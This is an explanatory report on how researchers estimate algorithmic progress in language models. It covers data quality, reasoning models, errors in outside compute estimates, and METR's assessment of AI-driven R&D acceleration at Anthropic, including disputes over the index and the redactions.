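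The result also depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a varied dataset that includes code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because those sources help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Patel and Han expect coding tests to give very different numbers.

They are cautious about applying the split to frontier models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. Many changes to architecture and training were valuable because they kept very large training runs stable, and an experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't measure that benefit. They say these limits help explain why their joint gain of 1.57× a year is so far below the 3× from the regression on loss.

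Steven Byrnes reaches a broadly similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and its proper tuning, have improved efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He suggests this 600-fold drop in cost could be 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from running the same calculations more efficiently, and 8× from better data.

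Byrnes based only the hardware factor on a measured trend. He chose the others to show that his account could fit the total, and he says he wrote the post quickly and is not an expert. Still, his learning-algorithm and data factors together come to 40× over seven years, or about 1.7× a year, which is close to Patel and Han's joint figure. Both calculations concern models at roughly GPT-2's level or below, where the gains that grow with scale are still small.

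Gundlach's team gave data a much smaller role. In the first version of their study, most of the 6,930× total came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, mainly the switch to the Transformer. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000× was about three times as large, and the team named better data as only one possible reason for the gap. Their result differs from Patel and Han's partly because they were explaining a fall in loss, while Patel and Han were explaining a rise in benchmark scores. The two results also apply to different scales. It is quite possible that data dominates in small models and architecture matters more in large ones, but nobody has published the same comparison near the frontier.

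Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds it plausible that better data explains the fast progress, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs. But he isn't convinced that the gains from data are large enough. Several studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, the most likely sources of very large reductions in compute.

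### Reasoning models and computation at answer time

OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, was released in 2024. It scored far higher on mathematics and science tests than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, with little extra training compute. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o. They used an S-shaped curve fitted to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models.

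Ho and Berg estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about 9× on GPQA Diamond. They repeated the calculation for MATH and OTIS Mock AIME, and for Anthropic's move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from about 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of 10×. Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, they could separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. The two contributed about equally, so a 10× gain would be roughly 3× from each.

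The second part is not an ordinary saving, because users have to pay for the extra computation every time they ask a question. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a study of how much developers' private methods contribute, left reasoning models out of its main data because its researchers had no figures for this computation.

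Many estimates also leave out post-training compute, which matters more for some recent models. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

Ho and Berg note that their estimate uses few models and that they had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. They also note that the GPT models on their curve differed in algorithms, as GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b do, so the true gain from reasoning could be larger than 10×.

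The estimated yearly rate depends on the period measured. A single 10× improvement multiplies the estimated gain by ten if researchers measure only the year it happened, but by about 1.6 a year if they average it over five years. Estimates that rely on scores from 2023 to 2025 will therefore overstate the long-run pace unless improvements of that size keep coming.

Longer answers don't fully explain newer models' advantage, however. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares models across a range of token budgets. On every benchmark in the study, later models tended to start solving tasks with fewer tokens, and on most they also reached higher scores at the largest budget. The study doesn't hold training compute constant, so it doesn't show how much of this improvement came from better algorithms.

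### Progress on tasks that developers did not target

Some of the improvement on benchmarks carries over to other tasks, which shouldn't happen if developers only prepared models for particular tests. In the study that selected web pages to resemble benchmarks, the team also trained models on pages chosen to resemble 39 other benchmarks, then tested them on the original ten. These models still matched or beat those trained on the standard datasets. Because the 39 included a lot of question answering, this is evidence that practice carries over to similar tests, but weaker evidence that it carries over to work that looks nothing like a test.

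Reasoning training has also helped fairly widely. Ho and Berg compared pairs of models across Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks and found that only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. The gains were largest in mathematics and similar subjects, where a computer can easily check answers and developers have put in the most effort. Scores barely improved on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Because benchmarks tend to consist of questions with checkable answers, a collection of them probably overstates how much reasoning training helps with ordinary work.

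A new test in an unusual field gives developers less chance to prepare. *AssayBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the results of laboratory experiments on genes, and Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters improved on it from one generation to the next. Their training compute differed, however. For example, Qwen2-7B was trained on 7 trillion tokens of text and Qwen1.5-7B on 4 trillion. The researchers leave open whether the later models understand biology better or have memorised more published results.

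Ho's best guess of 10× a year includes only a small allowance for tuning to benchmarks, because models generalise to some extent.

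## Evidence from inside AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rarely disclose how much compute they use to train a model, so estimates of algorithmic progress that include their models rely on outsiders' guesses. Outsiders can guess from a company's hardware. For example, a cluster of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, could do roughly 1.6 × 10^26 operations in three months at 40% of full speed. But a company also needs chips for experiments and for answering customers' questions, so anyone who assumes that one training run used the whole cluster will guess too high.

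Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

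The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a short forum post. It is an upper limit for most of the models, but Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" allows Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. In 2025, Anthropic had also corrected Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, telling him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Mollick's note about the correction.

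### What wrong compute figures do to the estimates

If outsiders had overestimated every frontier model's compute threefold, neither the yearly growth in compute nor the estimated gain from algorithms would change. The gain changes only if the error has grown or shrunk over time. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of 6× a year alongside compute growth of about 4.5× a year. If compute really grew 3× a year, algorithms must have contributed more, and the gain would be about 9× a year. Over three years, that would require outsiders' compute estimates to be right for the first models and 3.4 times too high for the last.

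This correction works because the slope comes from Meta's Llama models, whose size and training text Meta published. A researcher who fitted one line through all models, including closed ones, would also have to recalculate the slope. Slower growth in compute would make that line steeper, which would lower the estimated gain and offset some of the correction.

When an estimate compares models of equal capability, the direction of its error depends on which model's compute is wrong. Suppose a Claude model is the first to reach some score, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a rival matches it a year later with 10^25. The saving is fivefold, but anyone who thinks the Claude model took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP will report a fifteenfold saving. If the Claude model came second instead, the same mistake would make the saving look a third of its true size.

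Errors in compute still matter less than errors in the slope. Claude Fable 5 scored 162 on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, roughly 37 points more than GPT-4, released a little over three years earlier. With Ho and colleagues' slope, 37 points correspond to about 10,000 times as much compute. If training Fable 5 took 10^26 FLOP, about five times as much as GPT-4, algorithms must account for a factor of about 2,000, or 10× a year. If it took 10^27, they account for a factor of 200, or 5× a year. A tenfold uncertainty about Fable 5's compute therefore changes the estimated yearly gain by a factor of two.

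Kaplan's claim that algorithms dominated recent progress doesn't require unusually fast algorithmic progress. In Ho and colleagues' main estimate, algorithms account for 54% of the yearly rise in frontier capability. If compute grew 3× a year instead of 4.5×, the share from algorithms would be 66%.

### Loss curves from Anthropic and OpenAI

Kaplan also published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models since Claude 1, in reply to OpenAI's similar disclosure two weeks earlier. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

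Calculating a compute-equivalent gain from either curve requires knowing how much compute was used for each point. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's pretraining algorithms could still have improved, because a company can use better algorithms to reach the same loss with less compute. If GPT-5.2 had needed a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, that would be a tenfold compute-equivalent gain.

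The loss then fell steeply in 2026, to below 0.8. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and partly to automation. An estimate of algorithmic progress would have to separate the effect of the research from that of the compute.

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, improved in ability without a matching improvement in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but IT之家 reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Extra compute for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning presumably explain part of the rise here too.

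### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside examination of a company's progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's description of the data, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, and Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff.

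From Anthropic's capability index, METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering its other evidence as well, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This judgment covers only "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

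METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a constant growth rate in compute adds the same number of points every year, so it can't increase the pace. Using Ho and colleagues' figures, compute growth would have to jump from 4.5× to nearly 90× a year to produce a 1.9-fold speed-up on its own. Such a jump is hard to believe given Kaplan's statement that most of the 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Ordinary compute growth can still account for part of the rise in scores both before and after October 2025.

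METR credits AI with about 80% of the speed-up, while Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. In one version of his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling the pace of progress would then take about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stayed fixed, but only twice as much if research compute also doubled.

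This dispute matters for forecasts of runaway acceleration, but it doesn't affect the size of the compute-equivalent gain. A better training method saves the same amount of training compute whether a person or an AI system found it, and however many experiments that took.

In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. Under Tadepalli's formula, 12 times as much labour with the same research compute would make progress nearly four times as fast, about double the speedup the index shows. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

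### A few unreleased models

The estimated speed-up depends heavily on whether the newest models are included. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae. Kaplan's charts show three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心. Nobody outside Anthropic can test these models unless the company gives them access.

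One could argue from the public models alone, thezvi concedes, that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. A single jump and a lasting speed-up are hard to tell apart soon after the jump, but they lead to very different forecasts.

The cause of the Mythos jump is also hard to check. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump, quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains Anthropic could identify came from human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but would not publish the details. The essay gives more training compute as another likely factor. METR's compute data should help with this question, and METR says that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025.

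### Anthropic's version of the Epoch index

Anthropic calculates its scores with the same kind of statistical model as Epoch AI, but from a different set of tests. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic combines internal benchmarks with public ones.

A score of 170 on Anthropic's index doesn't necessarily mean the same ability as 170 on Epoch AI's public index, even though older models score about the same on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on each, and OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's and about 147 on a recent version of Epoch AI's. But if Anthropic's collection has more tests of the work its newest models do best, those models will score higher on its index than on Epoch AI's.

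Private test questions are less likely than public ones to leak into training data. But the company that writes them also trains the models, and outsiders can't check the questions for faults or see how closely the training resembles them.

The ratio of 1.9 would be distorted if the points on Anthropic's scale were unevenly spaced. For example, if a point near the top represents two-thirds as much improvement as a point lower down, the real speed-up is about 1.3-fold, which is at the bottom of METR's range.

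### From a faster index to a compute-equivalent gain

An index that rises 1.9 times as fast does not mean that the yearly compute-equivalent gain is 1.9 times as large. Converting one into the other requires the slope relating Anthropic's scores to compute, and the growth in Anthropic's compute. The following illustration uses Ho and colleagues' pace of 0.55 units a year, then the same pace multiplied by 1.9, with compute growing 4.5-fold a year throughout:

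| Assumed slope | Yearly gain at the old pace | Yearly gain at 1.9 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 2.7× | 26× |
| 0.168 | 6× | 110× |
| 0.12 | 22× | 1,300× |

If compute contributes the same number of points as before, the whole increase must come from algorithms. With the middle slope, algorithms would add points about 2.7 times as fast, rather than 1.9 times.

None of these figures is a credible estimate for Anthropic. A gain of 110× would mean that Anthropic could match a year-old model using less than 1% of the compute used to train that model. To establish that, someone would have to train models with the old and new methods at known levels of compute, or find two models that are equally capable. A faster-rising index could also reflect more compute for reinforcement learning, longer reasoning when models answer, or training that resembles the tests more closely.

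### Acceleration in the public data

Public scores also accelerated, but earlier. The public index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, a change that Epoch AI links to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

A single detection of this kind is weak evidence, because Ho and colleagues' method has a 38% false-alarm rate. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely with an acceleration as without one. In that case, someone who started at even odds that an acceleration had occurred should end up about 72% confident.

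*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) used a different check and found evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. Epoch AI fitted several curves to each measure, including a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, and compared how well they predicted results left out of the fit. Evidence from three measures is more convincing than one alarm, but the measures partly cover the same models, and a change in what developers train for would affect them all.

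It doesn't confirm METR's result, because nearly all of METR's baseline period comes after April 2024. If Anthropic had followed the public trend and both findings were right, Anthropic's pace since October 2025 would be about 3.6 times its pace in 2022 and 2023. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the recent doubling is a recovery.

The public index shows little sign of a second doubling. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 14. Anthropic may have accelerated while the frontier as a whole did not, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up. Its fastest progress may instead be in models it hasn't released. The different tests may also explain some of the gap.

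### Commercial interests and redactions

Anthropic knows how much compute it uses, which removes one of the largest uncertainties in outside estimates. But it chooses what to publish, and it could benefit from a reputation for efficient training. It was preparing to go public when METR's assessment appeared.

Anthropic also has a regulatory interest in reporting low compute figures, since some rules apply only to models above a compute threshold, often 10^26 FLOP, and low figures could help it avoid them. But in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that the company has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. He expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs. This makes it less likely that Anthropic published the figure to escape regulation,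 though McCandlish has no access to rivals' data to confirm the comparison.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

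METR is a better judge of these data than Anthropic, but not a fully independent one. It takes no payment for its assessments, but it discloses that AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens to run them, which it also uses for its research and engineering. The larger problem is that Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Even with the full data, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

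AI companies probably have better measurements of algorithmic progress than they have published. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they measure it every few months. If a company compares its new training method with the one from a few months earlier at the same compute, the comparison leaves out gains from inventions that both methods use. For example, the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs would not count as new progress. The company would also know the compute exactly and could choose it for both methods, which would avoid the selection bias in comparisons of released models. Davidson calls on companies to publish such data.
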